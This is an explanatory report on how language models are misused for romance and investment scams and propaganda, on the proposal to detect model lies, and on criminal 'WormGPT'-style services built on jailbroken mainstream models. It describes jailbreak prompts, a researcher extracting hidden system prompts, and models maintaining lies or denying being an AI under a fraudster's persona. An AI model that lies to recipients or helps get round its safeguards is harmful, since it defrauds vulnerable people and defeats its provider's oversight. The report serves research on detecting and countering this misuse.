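# Language models in scams, disinformation and propaganda, and whether lie detection could help

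## What it means for a language model to be used to deceive

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that continues or replies to the text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Most of their users want help with ordinary work, but some use them to write scam messages, keep up fraudulent conversations or produce propaganda. In 2023, a group of researchers suggested that detecting a model's lies might help against such misuse. Whether lie detection could help depends partly on what it means for a program to lie and partly on who is doing the deceiving.

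### The people around the model

Suppose a fraudster has a chatbot write to strangers on a dating site as a widowed engineer. The engineer is attentive and writes every day. He says he cannot meet anyone because he works on an oil rig, and after some weeks he says he needs money for an operation. This is an old story, and the only new part is that nobody has to type the messages. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, lists both the oil rig and the medical bill among the usual lies of romance scammers, who set up a fake profile, build trust by chatting several times a day and then ask for money.

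The model that writes them is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, so that its performance improves. The trained network can complete a text fluently but is not yet much use as a chatbot. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples so that it follows instructions and keeps up a persona. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

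The fraudster steers the finished model with a prompt, the text that the model receives before it writes. A prompt can be one short question or several pages of instructions that the person at the other end never sees. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot with long, hidden prompts to study romance-baiting scams, in which a fraudster builds an online relationship over weeks and then leads the victim into a fake investment. One of its personas was also an engineer, a 31-year-old freelance software developer from Mumbai. Each morning the system put together a new prompt from the persona's life story, the aims of the conversation, an agenda for the day and summaries of earlier chats. Volunteers who did not know they were writing to a program chatted with it for a week. A fraudster with suitable examples could also fine-tune a model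 to play the engineer, and would then need a shorter prompt or none.

Safety training hinders some of this, but less than one might expect. A model may well refuse an open request to defraud someone, but a message asking a lonely person how their day went is harmless by itself, and Gressel and colleagues point out that safeguards work less well when the harm emerges only from a long exchange. A fraudster can also use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, and which its developer cannot recall after release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the safeguards of such models are easier to remove, and people can use the models where nobody is monitoring. A model with little or no safety training, or with that training removed, is often called uncensored.

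The discussion below distinguishes three parties. The provider is the company that runs a model and sells or gives access to it. The operator, here the fraudster, controls the model and decides what to tell it to do. The recipient reads what the model writes or talks to it. An operator who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no provider monitoring them.

All three appear in a case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). OpenAI banned a group of accounts behind a romance scam that very likely originated in Cambodia. The operators bought social media advertisements for a dating service aimed at young Indonesian men. The advertisements led to a chatbot instructed to pose as a flirtatious receptionist, which offered the men a menu of women and relationships and sent them on to the messaging app Telegram. There, human workers using ChatGPT continued the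 conversations alongside automated messages. OpenAI describes this mixture of manual and automated work as unusual. More commonly, a person stays in the conversation and uses the model as a writing aid. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a network that used ChatGPT to invent personas and to write and translate messages to targets. Gressel and colleagues found a similar pattern when they interviewed 34 scam compound insiders from late 2024 into 2025. All 34 reported daily use of ChatGPT, but none reported that a model had taken over the whole of the trust-building stage. The fully automatic engineer is therefore a simplified case, which is useful because all the words have a single author.

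### What counts as a lie

In everyday speech the engineer's messages are plainly lies, but a detector needs a more exact definition that people can test. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines a model's answer as a lie if it is wrong and the model "knows" the correct answer. Here "knows" means only that the model gives the correct answer when asked in the ordinary way.

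The researchers first asked each model many questions plainly, with no reason to answer falsely and with the randomness in its output turned off. They kept the questions it got right. If the model later answered one of these wrongly, under another prompt or after fine-tuning, they counted the answer as a lie. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave New York City as the capital of France when told to lie. As a control, the researchers added questions about invented facts, such as the details of a fictional character, and put the right answer in the prompt, so that any other answer was clearly a lie. They also included questions about the model itself, such as whether it is an AI, since a model might lie about this to pass for a human.

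Suppose a suspicious recipient asks the engineer whether he is a machine, and the chatbot playing him says no. If the same model says it is an AI when asked without the persona, its denial is a lie under this definition.

A false statement from a model is not necessarily deceptive, because models also hallucinate. They produce statements that are wrong or make no sense because of gaps in what they have learned or faults in how they draw conclusions from it. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, show how this can happen even when every sentence in the training text is true. A model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may assign a fair probability to "Leila owns a cat", which is not in the training text and may be false. Researchers disagree about what "hallucination" covers, and Pacchiardi and colleagues allow that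 one could treat lies as a subclass of it. It is clearer to separate the two and reserve "hallucination" for a false statement from a model that has not shown it can answer correctly.

Errors in the training text produce a different kind of falsehood. A model may repeat a myth that is common enough on the internet. Weidinger and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, assigned high likelihoods to false claims, and in which larger models did worse than smaller ones. The definition of a lie excludes these cases because it covers only questions the model can answer correctly when asked plainly, and here the model gives the same myth when asked plainly.

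People can also deceive without saying anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend John asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him the night before. Mary misleads John but, on the usual view, does not lie to him. The engineer could do the same by accurately reporting how much the price of a cryptocurrency rose last year, just before he recommends a fake trading site. Weidinger and colleagues note that leaving out critical information can also create a harmful false belief.

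Philosophers do not all agree on a definition of lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the traditional one, which is that to lie is to tell another person something you believe is false, intending them to believe it is true. This differs from the test for models in two ways. First, the statement does not have to be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner invents a hiding place for his comrade, and he has still lied even though the comrade turns out to be there. Second, the speaker must intend to deceive, though *Lying and Deception*, a philosophical article, reports that several philosophers have recently argued against this requirement. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave it out because "intention" has no clear meaning for a language model. They observe, however, that the lies in their experiments resembled human ones in some ways. The false answers were almost always plausible,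 and GPT-3.5 stood by them in more than 80% of cases when asked follow-up questions.

In the case of the engineer, the intention to deceive is the fraudster's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that a person can lie to another through an intermediary that is not a person, as when somebody enters false answers at a cash machine. The comparison is only rough, because the fraudster may never read most of what the chatbot writes. The narrower definition is useful for detection because one can check whether it is met by asking the model questions, without having to question the fraudster, who is unavailable.

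### Lies that somebody wants and lies that nobody wants

Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish two partly overlapping situations in which lying models can cause harm. In the first, an outside party controls the model and makes it lie. Anyone trying to detect the lie from the other end of the conversation cannot inspect the model's internals, and often does not know which model it is or whether a prompt or fine-tuning made it lie. In the second, a developer's own model lies although the developer never wanted it to. For example, developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers, which might teach a model to produce false text that raters find convincing. The developer can inspect the model's internals, and could use a lie detector during training to reward honesty.

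The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes misuse, where people deliberately use AI systems to cause harm, from malfunction, where the systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways. Fraud and propaganda are misuse. The model may be working exactly as its operator wishes, so the question is what other people can do about the misuse.

### Scams, disinformation and propaganda

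A scam tricks people into handing over money, or something that leads to money, such as a password. Disinformation is false information spread by people who know it is false, while misinformation is false information spread without intent to mislead. Propaganda is organised communication meant to move an audience towards a political aim, and its claims may be true or false. An influence operation is a coordinated campaign whose organisers hide who they are. Every statement in such a campaign might be true, as when a government invents hundreds of citizens to repeat an accurate criticism of its rival.

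Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2021 report by Weidinger and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, to explain how people might misuse language models. The report divides malicious uses into four categories.

The report first discusses cheaper and more effective disinformation. One example is a college student's blog post, written by GPT-3 with little or no human editing, that reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News. Few readers noticed that a model had written it. The report describes the false appearance of majority opinion as arguably a bigger danger than false articles. It cites the US government's 2017 consultation on net neutrality, which was overwhelmed by automated submissions made without modern language models.

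Weidinger and colleagues illustrate fraud, scams and targeted manipulation with an invented exchange in which a model tries to get someone's bank details by posing as a relative planning a birthday present. They expected models to help scammers by making messages more personal and automating conversation, rather than by making scam emails much cheaper, since mass email already cost almost nothing. In 2021, most scams opened with an automated message, and a human took over as soon as the victim replied. A program that could handle the first few exchanges would identify gullible people at little cost.

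The category of code for cyberattacks and weapons has less to do with deceiving people, but the report mentions an experiment in which GPT-2, an even earlier model, wrote false reports of security threats that expert analysts believed. Such reports could distract analysts from real weaknesses. The remaining category, illegitimate surveillance and censorship, includes using a model to find writing that criticises a government, which doesn't require deceiving anyone. This category's connection with deception is indirect. For example, censoring online encyclopaedias also affects the models that developers later train on them.

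Weidinger and colleagues labelled all four categories "anticipated", meaning that further analysis was needed to establish how likely they were. They finished the work in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, includes a table adapted from their taxonomy that lists cheaper disinformation as "observed" instead.

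### The proposal of 2023

Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote that bad actors were already using language models for scams, disinformation and propaganda, and gave the example of WormGPT, a service sold to criminals. They argued that such threats often involve AI systems that lie, so lie detection "could be a part of the solution". They compared it with spam filters, which have reduced the nuisance of spam without ending it.

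The argument behind the proposal appears in an endnote. Someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory can use a prompt or some fine-tuning to make a language model argue for it. But the model has learned from web text that will have included many facts that contradict the theory. Those facts remain in the model, and a lie detector might pick up the conflict. To avoid detection, the operator would have to erase the relevant knowledge, which nobody had a reliable method for doing, or train a new model on text with those facts filtered out, which would be difficult and expensive.

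Their own detector asks the model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie. It is a black-box detector, which means it uses only a model's outputs. A white-box detector instead uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it reads and writes. A recipient of the engineer's messages cannot see these activations.

### Measuring a detector

A detector of either type usually produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score must be before it counts as an alarm. That cut-off is the threshold. Suppose that a detector scores ten statements from 0 to 1, with higher scores for likelier lies. Five of the statements are lies and score 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30. The other five are honest and score 0.65, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The true-positive rate is the share of the lies that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate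 is the share of the honest statements that it flags by mistake. Both depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | Lies flagged | True-positive rate | Honest statements flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 5 | 0% |

Researchers often summarize such a detector's performance with a single number, the AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The example has 25 possible pairs of a lie and an honest statement. The lie at 0.60 scores below one honest statement, the one at 0.65, and the lie at 0.30 scores below two.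 The lie scores higher in the other 22 pairs, so the AUC is 22/25, or 0.88.

A user needs a threshold to act on the detector's results, although the AUC is calculated without one. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. One threshold would have worked for many of their experiments, but some needed a different one, and a user can find it only with examples already labelled as lies or as honest.

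How often an alarm is correct depends on both rates and on the base rate, the share of all statements that are lies. If the same detector, with its threshold at 0.50, screens 1,000 statements of which 10 are lies, then at the rates in the table it flags 8 of the lies and 198 of the 990 honest statements, so about one alarm in 26 is correct.

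## WormGPT and other language models sold to criminals

WormGPT, the example Pacchiardi and colleagues gave, had gone on sale only a few months before they wrote. Many similar products have followed. These malicious model services sell criminals access to either an uncensored model or a mainstream one whose safeguards the seller has bypassed. Whether anyone could catch such a model lying depends on what the model is and who runs it, and sellers often misrepresent both. The benefit of catching it would also depend on how much criminals actually use these services.

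### WormGPT's six weeks on sale

WormGPT was in development by early 2023 and went on sale at the end of June. Sources give different starting dates, mainly because they date different events. *Hype vs. Reality*, a report by Sancho and Ciancaglini for the security company Trend Micro, reproduces a March 2023 post announcing WormGPT as a project in development on Hack Forums, a large English-language forum where cybercrime tools are widely traded. The seller later claimed to have been working on it since February, according to Outpost24's *Dark AI tools*, which dates the first offer for sale to 28 June. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says WormGPT emerged in July, when the seller took it to a second, Russian-speaking forum and a security company first tested it.

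WormGPT's seller, who called himself Last, charged €100 a month, €550 a year or €5,000 for a private installation, and promised a chatbot for "all sorts of illegal stuff". He told Krebs on Security (2023), the website of the journalist Brian Krebs, that it ran on GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model with about six billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. He also said it was trained on an enormous amount of data. According to Unit 42, this data allegedly included malware, descriptions of security holes and templates for phishing messages, which impersonate a trusted sender to obtain passwords, money or access. Nobody outside the project seems to have checked any of these claims. Sancho and Ciancaglini nevertheless thought WormGPT was most likely the only real custom model that anyone mentioned on Hack Forums.

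Much of WormGPT's fame came from a single email. In July the security company SlashNext asked it to write a message pressuring an employee to pay a fake invoice, a fraud known as business email compromise. SlashNext's Daniel Kelley called the results "unsettling" and the email "remarkably persuasive". A security company's praise for one email is weak evidence that it would work, since only a trial on recipients could show how many people it would fool. Krebs on Security reproduced the message, and two readers commented that it had more or less all the usual warning signs.

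Krebs identified Last as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old programmer from Porto, by tracing an old Hack Forums username to TikTok and Instagram. Morais was happy to talk. He said that about 200 customers had paid so far and that only about a third of the work was his own. By then customers had been asking WormGPT for scams and for ransomware, programs that lock a victim's files until the victim pays. The advertisements had more or less invited such requests, but Morais was now adding restrictions. He said he had blocked murder, kidnapping, ransomware and financial crime, among other subjects, and was working on blocking business email compromise, the use that had made WormGPT famous. On the forums he still promised malware that antivirus programs would miss.

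Krebs published his article on 8 August 2023. Sales stopped that day or the next, and the seller blamed the publicity. In a farewell message quoted by Outpost24, the seller called WormGPT "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and added that anyone could get similar results from GPT-J, or better ones from ChatGPT.

### FraudGPT and the sellers who delivered nothing

The best-known imitator, FraudGPT, appeared on 22 July 2023. Its seller, CanadianKingpin12, already sold services for card fraud and money laundering. Within days the seller was also offering DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT, mostly for around $100 a month. Sancho and Ciancaglini report that the seller claimed more than 3,000 successful users in the first advertisements. Outpost24 reports that the seller claimed a suspiciously close number of sales for an entire criminal career since 2019.

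Starting on 3 August, CanadianKingpin12 deleted the advertisements, forum posts and demonstration videos. Sancho and Ciancaglini never found proof that any of the four products worked. They reasoned that WormGPT's team had needed months to build one customised model, so a reseller was unlikely to have four, each with its own development and computing costs. They guessed that the products passed customers' requests to ChatGPT or Google's Bard through stolen accounts.

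Kaspersky's *WormGPT-mimicking phishing scams surface on the Darknet* (September 2023) described a series of websites that appeared to scam would-be buyers by selling fake access to WormGPT. Some required payment in advance for a trial version.

### What researchers found when they bought the products

In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to buy these services and find out what was inside them. "Malla" is short for a malicious application built on a large language model. They searched nine underground markets and forums and collected 13,353 listings posted between 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, and October 2023. They sorted these with GPT-4 and then by hand, which left 25 listings in which 11 sellers advertised 14 services. The market was therefore small, but it grew quickly. The first listing dates from April 2023, and the number rose from two to twelve during July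 and August.

They also searched Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where anyone can publish a chatbot by adding instructions to an existing model. A keyword search found 749 candidates, and a classifier for offensive content flagged 571 of them. They then sent these chatbots the kinds of requests shown in sellers' advertisements, repeating each request three times, and kept every chatbot that gave a usable answer at least once. That left 198 public projects, 125 on Poe and 73 on FlowGPT.

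Of the 212 services and projects, 93.4% could write malicious code, 41.5% could write phishing emails and 17.5% could build scam websites. The first figure can be reproduced only if all 14 services are counted, but the researchers never obtained five of them, and the abilities listed for those five are only what the sellers advertised. The gap between code and email may partly reflect how they were tested. Of the 45 sample requests, 35 asked for code and only five for phishing emails, and an email did not count if a broad audience would find it hard to read.

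Some of the services did work. The researchers bought seven and got two more as free samples. They found that WolfGPT wrote readable phishing emails that got past a spam filter, and that DarkGPT and EscapeGPT wrote working malicious code that antivirus scanners missed. The seller of DarkBERT became frightened when the researchers asked what it could do, and refused to sell it to them.

These services mostly relied on ordinary language models. BadGPT and XXXGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and WolfGPT and Evil-GPT on older OpenAI models. CodeGPT and MakerGPT were collections of jailbreak prompts, which get a mainstream model to disregard its safety training. FreedomGPT pointed to an uncensored variant of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The public projects used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and an uncensored model called Pygmalion.

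The services were fragile because they depended on other companies' models. Three stopped working when OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024, and two more disappeared with the websites that hosted them, so by March only four of the nine still ran. The free projects lasted better, with 150 of the 198 still available even though the researchers had reported them to both platforms in the autumn of 2023.

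On FlowGPT, the average malicious project had 10,603 uses, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary projects. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign of how extensively language models are misused. But they chose the malicious projects based on what the tools could produce, and did not see what users asked for. People may want an unrestricted chatbot for jokes, sex or curiosity, and nobody knows how many of the uses were related to crime.

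The chatbots cost about $5 to $199 a month. The researchers compared this with an ordinary piece of malware sold for $399 on the same forums, and concluded that the chatbots were a cheap way to get malicious code.

Their estimate of what a seller could earn comes from two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used. These received 84 payments worth $28,325 in total between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The final payment arrived more than a month after Last announced the end of the project, and it is unclear who was still collecting the money. Outpost24 thinks Last may have sold WormGPT to its developer, who ran a separate channel and a website. In July, however, Last had insisted that there was no website and that anyone else offering WormGPT was a reseller or a scammer.

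Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and a third service, BLACKHATGPT. All three websites promised to email access automatically after payment, but no access ever came. Other buyers complained on the forums that the same had happened to them. Some of the $28,325 may therefore have come from buyers who were themselves scammed. The website selling WormGPT was still online in June 2024.

### From product to brand

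After the original WormGPT was gone, anybody could use its name. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* reports that Vitaly Simonovich, of the security company Cato Networks, obtained two later products called WormGPT. Sellers had advertised them on BreachForums, one in October 2024 and the other in February 2025. Both would write phishing emails and code for stealing passwords. Both also had instructions not to reveal their prompts, but Simonovich extracted them. One prompt named Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI. The other showed that the product was a layer of instructions on top of Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

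Unit 42 describes another successor, which it calls WormGPT 4 to distinguish it from the others. Its sales campaign began around 27 September 2025. Its developers neither confirm nor deny that it is a mainstream model with its safeguards bypassed. In Unit 42's tests, it wrote a working program to encrypt the PDF files on a Windows computer and a ransom note that gave the victim 72 hours to pay. KawaiiGPT, which Unit 42 dates to July 2025, is free and took the testers less than five minutes to set up. It wrote a conventional phishing message in which an invented bank asked customers to verify their accounts.

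| Service | On sale from | Advertised price | Model behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | June 2023 | €100 a month | GPT-J 6B, according to the seller |
| FraudGPT | July 2023 | $90 a month | Unknown |
| WolfGPT | July 2023 | $150 once | OpenAI's Davinci-002 |
| Evil-GPT | August 2023 | $10 once | OpenAI's Davinci-003 |
| BadGPT | August 2023 | $120 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 |
| WormGPT (first Cato variant) | October 2024 | About €550 a year | Mistral AI's Mixtral |
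| WormGPT (second Cato variant) | February 2025 | About €550 a year | xAI's Grok |
| KawaiiGPT | July 2025 | Free | Its own, according to the creator |
| WormGPT 4 | September 2025 | $50 a month, or $220 for life | Undisclosed |

Lifetime access to WormGPT 4, including its source code, costs less than half as much as one year of the original WormGPT did. The low price strongly suggests that the seller did not spend heavily on building a model, although a free competitor may also have helped lower the price.

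Xanthorox was advertised as a custom, self-hosted AI that would write malware and phishing campaigns, but Google's security analysts found that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Google's own Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) concludes that criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on established ones instead. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, largely agrees. It describes WormGPT as a generic trademark for unrestricted AI, and the current versions as short-lived marketing fronts that share no code with the original.

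This matters for any plan to detect lies, because the original provider often still runs the model behind a malicious service. If a fraudster's request goes through a product called WormGPT to Grok, it runs on machines where xAI, or a company working with it, could in principle inspect both the text and the model's activations. Google could close the accounts behind Xanthorox for the same reason. No company had such access to the original WormGPT, if its seller was telling the truth about GPT-J. The same may be true of the Mixtral variant, because Mistral AI has published the model's weights.

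### Alarming reports and bored criminals

Security companies have mostly described this market as a serious and growing danger. Unit 42 calls WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT "a new baseline for digital risk" and argues that such models remove the need for skill, because a beginner can now produce in minutes what once took an experienced attacker hours or days. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that the underground market for AI tools matured in 2025 and made attacks easier for people with little skill or money. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the yearly cybercrime assessment of the European Union's police agency, likewise warns that AI tools in general lower the barrier to entry and let criminals work on a larger scale.

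Unit 42's evidence on the malicious services consists of advertisements, its own tests and audience figures. WormGPT 4's Telegram channel had 571 subscribers. KawaiiGPT's creator reported more than 500 registered users, and its channel had 180 members in early November 2025. The tests show only what the products can write when a security researcher prompts them, and a subscriber may be a criminal, a curious teenager or another security researcher.

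Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied what people on underground forums write about these tools. They used the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, which spans more than 15 years. They searched it for terms such as "GPT" and "Claude" and extracted 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and December 2025. Software grouped these by topic. Two researchers read 3,203 of them closely, and one of the two also went through more than 20,000 further discussions.

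Hughes and colleagues chose 600 of the 3,203 threads by random sampling, half of it spread across topics. A language model picked out the other 2,603 because they seemed to concern coding with AI. Hughes and colleagues found that the model's selection alone would have been "wholly misleading", because it consisted of long debates about programming and missed more common uses of AI. They later extended the collection to July 2026 and read another 575 threads.

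The researchers call products such as WormGPT "Dark AI". Sellers promoted these on most of the major forums until late 2024, and many users wanted them, preferably for free. But the researchers found very little evidence of anyone using them. People asked for access, speculated about the future of hacking, or posted excited excerpts in which a chatbot talked about crime in very general terms. Reviewers often said the tools were not particularly useful and complained that they could not produce working code without an expert's help. The researchers found no significant evidence that any beginner had learned to hack from one or built a working tool with it. Talk of Dark AI has declined since early 2024, and discussion of how to get round the safeguards of mainstream models has largely replaced it.

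Hughes and colleagues explain the disappointment partly by how cybercrime works. Most of it depends on ready-made scripts and rented services, so beginners who cannot write malware buy or copy it. A chatbot that writes poor malware adds little, because forums have met this need for years. Beginners also value belonging to a community of hackers, which a chatbot cannot give them.

The researchers did find AI use spreading elsewhere, though almost none of it required a model made for criminals. The main use was in schemes that earn very little per attempt and so depend on volume, such as filling websites with machine-written articles to collect advertising money, running social media bots and selling hastily made e-books. Some people used chatbots, synthetic images and cloned voices in romance scams, and others sold fake nude pictures of real women for a dollar each. People who could already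 program used mainstream assistants to save time, often in their legitimate jobs. From January 2026 they took up Claude in large numbers, much as ordinary programmers did.

The collection may miss successful criminals because they keep quiet. Its forums are open to anyone, while better organised groups talk in private or have moved to Telegram and Discord. Hughes and colleagues accept this, but argue that a method that worked would normally leave traces, because somebody would start selling it, or at least lessons in it. This did happen with the bots and the machine-written websites. Their argument is persuasive for ordinary forum users but weaker for professionals.

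The researchers had seen no credible account of criminals finding new security holes with a language model. Then, in May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that well-known cybercriminals had planned a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped them find and exploit the flaw, because the code had the tidy textbook style of a language model and included an invented severity score. Google did not believe that the model was Gemini. Nothing in the report connects the exploit with a malicious model service, so it gives no reason to think better of WormGPT. But the case does suggest that open forums are a poor place to look for the most capable criminals.

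### Do the safeguards work?

Hughes and colleagues wrote as critics of the AI industry, and were somewhat surprised to find that its safeguards help. In 2023, forum users easily shared workarounds. From late 2024, they complained that working ones were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many turned to open-weight models, where a workaround keeps working because the model doesn't change. But users found these models slower and much less capable, and running them requires expensive hardware. Workarounds for mainstream models were still circulating in 2026, and had become increasingly elaborate.

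The trade in fake nude pictures also suggests that safeguards have some effect, since nobody would pay a stranger for such pictures if every image generator made them on request. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the price could be used as a rough measure of how well the safeguards work.

This evidence is indirect, and it concerns how much harder safeguards make misuse. A safeguard that fails once a week can still ruin a business that needs a model to answer thousands of requests reliably, but it hardly hinders someone who wants a single email. Sellers could still get Grok to write phishing messages in 2025, as the products from Cato's investigation show. Much of what forum users wanted from a chatbot was ordinary programming help, which they could get without bypassing safeguards.

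### What criminals are known to have done

There is little evidence of actual use. Buyers sent money to WormGPT's addresses, and Morais gave a customer count that nobody can check. Lin and colleagues found favourable reviews for four services, Evil-GPT, WolfGPT, FreedomGPT and DarkGPT, which at least suggests that some buyers received something and liked it. But reviews on criminal markets are not very reliable, and none of these investigations traced a message from a malicious model service to a person who lost money because of it. Rapid7 states that most FraudGPT buyers use it to run frauds from start to finish, but gives no supporting cases or figures.

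Sophos' *AI in the underground*, based on forum posts up to the spring of 2026, reports that only a limited number of criminals had made generative AI part of their tools for deceiving people. The company's researchers could not confirm many of the claims they read. Use may be limited among forum users but not in organised scam operations. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that daily use of ChatGPT is normal in those operations.

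When criminals do spend effort and money, they increasingly spend it on access to the same models that everyone else uses. Sophos found sellers offering shared or brokered access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and Rapid7 found stolen AI accounts for sale. After January 2026, Hughes and colleagues noticed a growing number of scammers pretending to resell Claude subscriptions, much as others had once pretended to sell WormGPT. Google's analysts describe attackers who register accounts automatically, use up the free trials and move on to new accounts, so they can use the best models anonymously and cheaply. They would have less reason to do this if the products made for criminals worked well.

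## How language models are used in scams, and what the scams cost

In most online scams, a fraudster contacts strangers, manipulates the emotions of those who reply, and then takes their money. OpenAI calls these three stages the ping, the zing and the sting. Gressel and colleagues, who studied the slower romance-baiting scams, call the stages hook, line and sinker. Criminals now use language models at every stage, but least for taking the money.

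The last stage also needs the fewest people. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors, about scam compounds. These are sites in Southeast Asia where criminal groups run large-scale online fraud, often with forced labour. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and built trust. The other 13% managed the operation, laundered the money, ran the technology and took over victims who were ready to pay. The researchers based these figures on insiders' accounts, floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched and staffing data that personnel staff confirmed. The percentages describe only one division, but insiders from other compounds also said that senior specialists handle the final stage.

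### First contact

The opening message has to reach many people and get a few of them to answer. In one scam OpenAI reported in February 2025, fraudsters looked for American men in their forties who worked in medicine, and replied to their social media posts about golf. In June 2025 the company described an operation it named "Wrong Number", which sent text messages offering implausibly high pay for very little work. Such offers are typical of task scams, in which victims do trivial online jobs and then have to pay to release earnings that don't exist.

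At this stage, a model mainly replaces a translator and a copywriter. Scam messages used to be full of mistakes because the people writing them barely knew the language. OpenAI found that fraudsters used ChatGPT to make messages more engaging and less obviously foreign. Some insiders told Gressel and colleagues about trials in which a model wrote many versions of a "wrong number" greeting, but fewer than 35% of the 34 people interviewed about AI reported this kind of automation.

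Workers then sort the people who reply by asking about their age, job, city, family, hobbies and investment experience in the first few conversations. They drop anyone who has little money, answers rarely or keeps having doubts. The next stage takes weeks, so they reserve it for people who are likely to pay a lot.

However, a scammer still needs phone numbers, social media accounts or an advertising budget to deliver the messages. OpenAI judges, from evidence it calls fragmentary, that how a scam reaches its targets matters a great deal to its success, regardless of how much AI it uses. The Cambodian dating scam described earlier, which OpenAI named "Date Bait", depended on paid advertisements aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining.

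### Building trust or fear

In a romance-baiting scam, the worker poses as someone else for weeks or months. One trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that she played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. Her managers chose this job because most men would not ask many questions about it. Workers learned such roles from playbooks and pasted replies from prepared scripts.

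ChatGPT has made the scripts more flexible. Workers paste in a victim's latest messages, or the whole conversation, and ask for a reply that fits. They also use it to translate into languages including Arabic, Spanish and Italian, and to rewrite rough drafts in a particular style, such as an upper-class professional's. At least three-quarters of the 34 insiders described these uses. Fewer mentioned managers who handed out collections of successful prompts, and trials in which one worker used a model to talk to several victims at once.

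Reuters (2025) heard much the same from three people who had escaped or left forced labour in the compounds. Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who spent about four months in one on the border between Myanmar and Thailand, called ChatGPT "the most-used AI tool to help scammers do their thing". Fraudsters also use other companies' models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Reuters that people use Claude to make their messages more believable, and that scammers increasingly use AI throughout a scam. Anthropic has banned scammers it caught using Claude for phishing.

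OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes scam networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most of their requests to ChatGPT were for simple tasks like translation, but one Cambodian network had it write detailed biographies for invented investment experts and the staff of invented trading firms, then social media posts in each character's voice. When a target wrote back, the scammers often pasted the message into ChatGPT and asked it to reply as the same character.

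Another network, also likely in Cambodia, invented a group of investors. It sent bulk text messages to American phone numbers, including one belonging to an OpenAI investigator, inviting people to join WhatsApp groups with names like that of a real investment firm. Anyone who joined would soon see about half a dozen people discussing investments, one of them an expert and the others traders of varying confidence. Eventually the expert would suggest that the newcomer invest too. The scammers had written every part and translated the conversation from Chinese in a single block. Producing such a conversation in a foreign language used to take several fluent writers, or a lot of work by one.

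Other scams rely on fear or desperation. In an operation it calls "False Witness", which very likely also came from Cambodia, OpenAI found scammers who offered to recover money that people had lost to earlier scams. They posed as at least six law firms that did not exist, as real lawyers, and as the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where Americans report online fraud to the FBI. They told victims that the International Criminal Court supervised their work. Again, they used ChatGPT mostly for translation, sometimes asking for American English or the style of a lawyer. Some accounts also used OpenAI's models to produce fake bar association cards, and confidentiality agreements that would discourage victims from asking anyone else for help.

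None of these methods is new. OpenAI concluded that most of the scammers it banned in 2025 were using AI to run existing types of scams faster and on a larger scale. Its evidence comes only from accounts it caught.

### Taking the money

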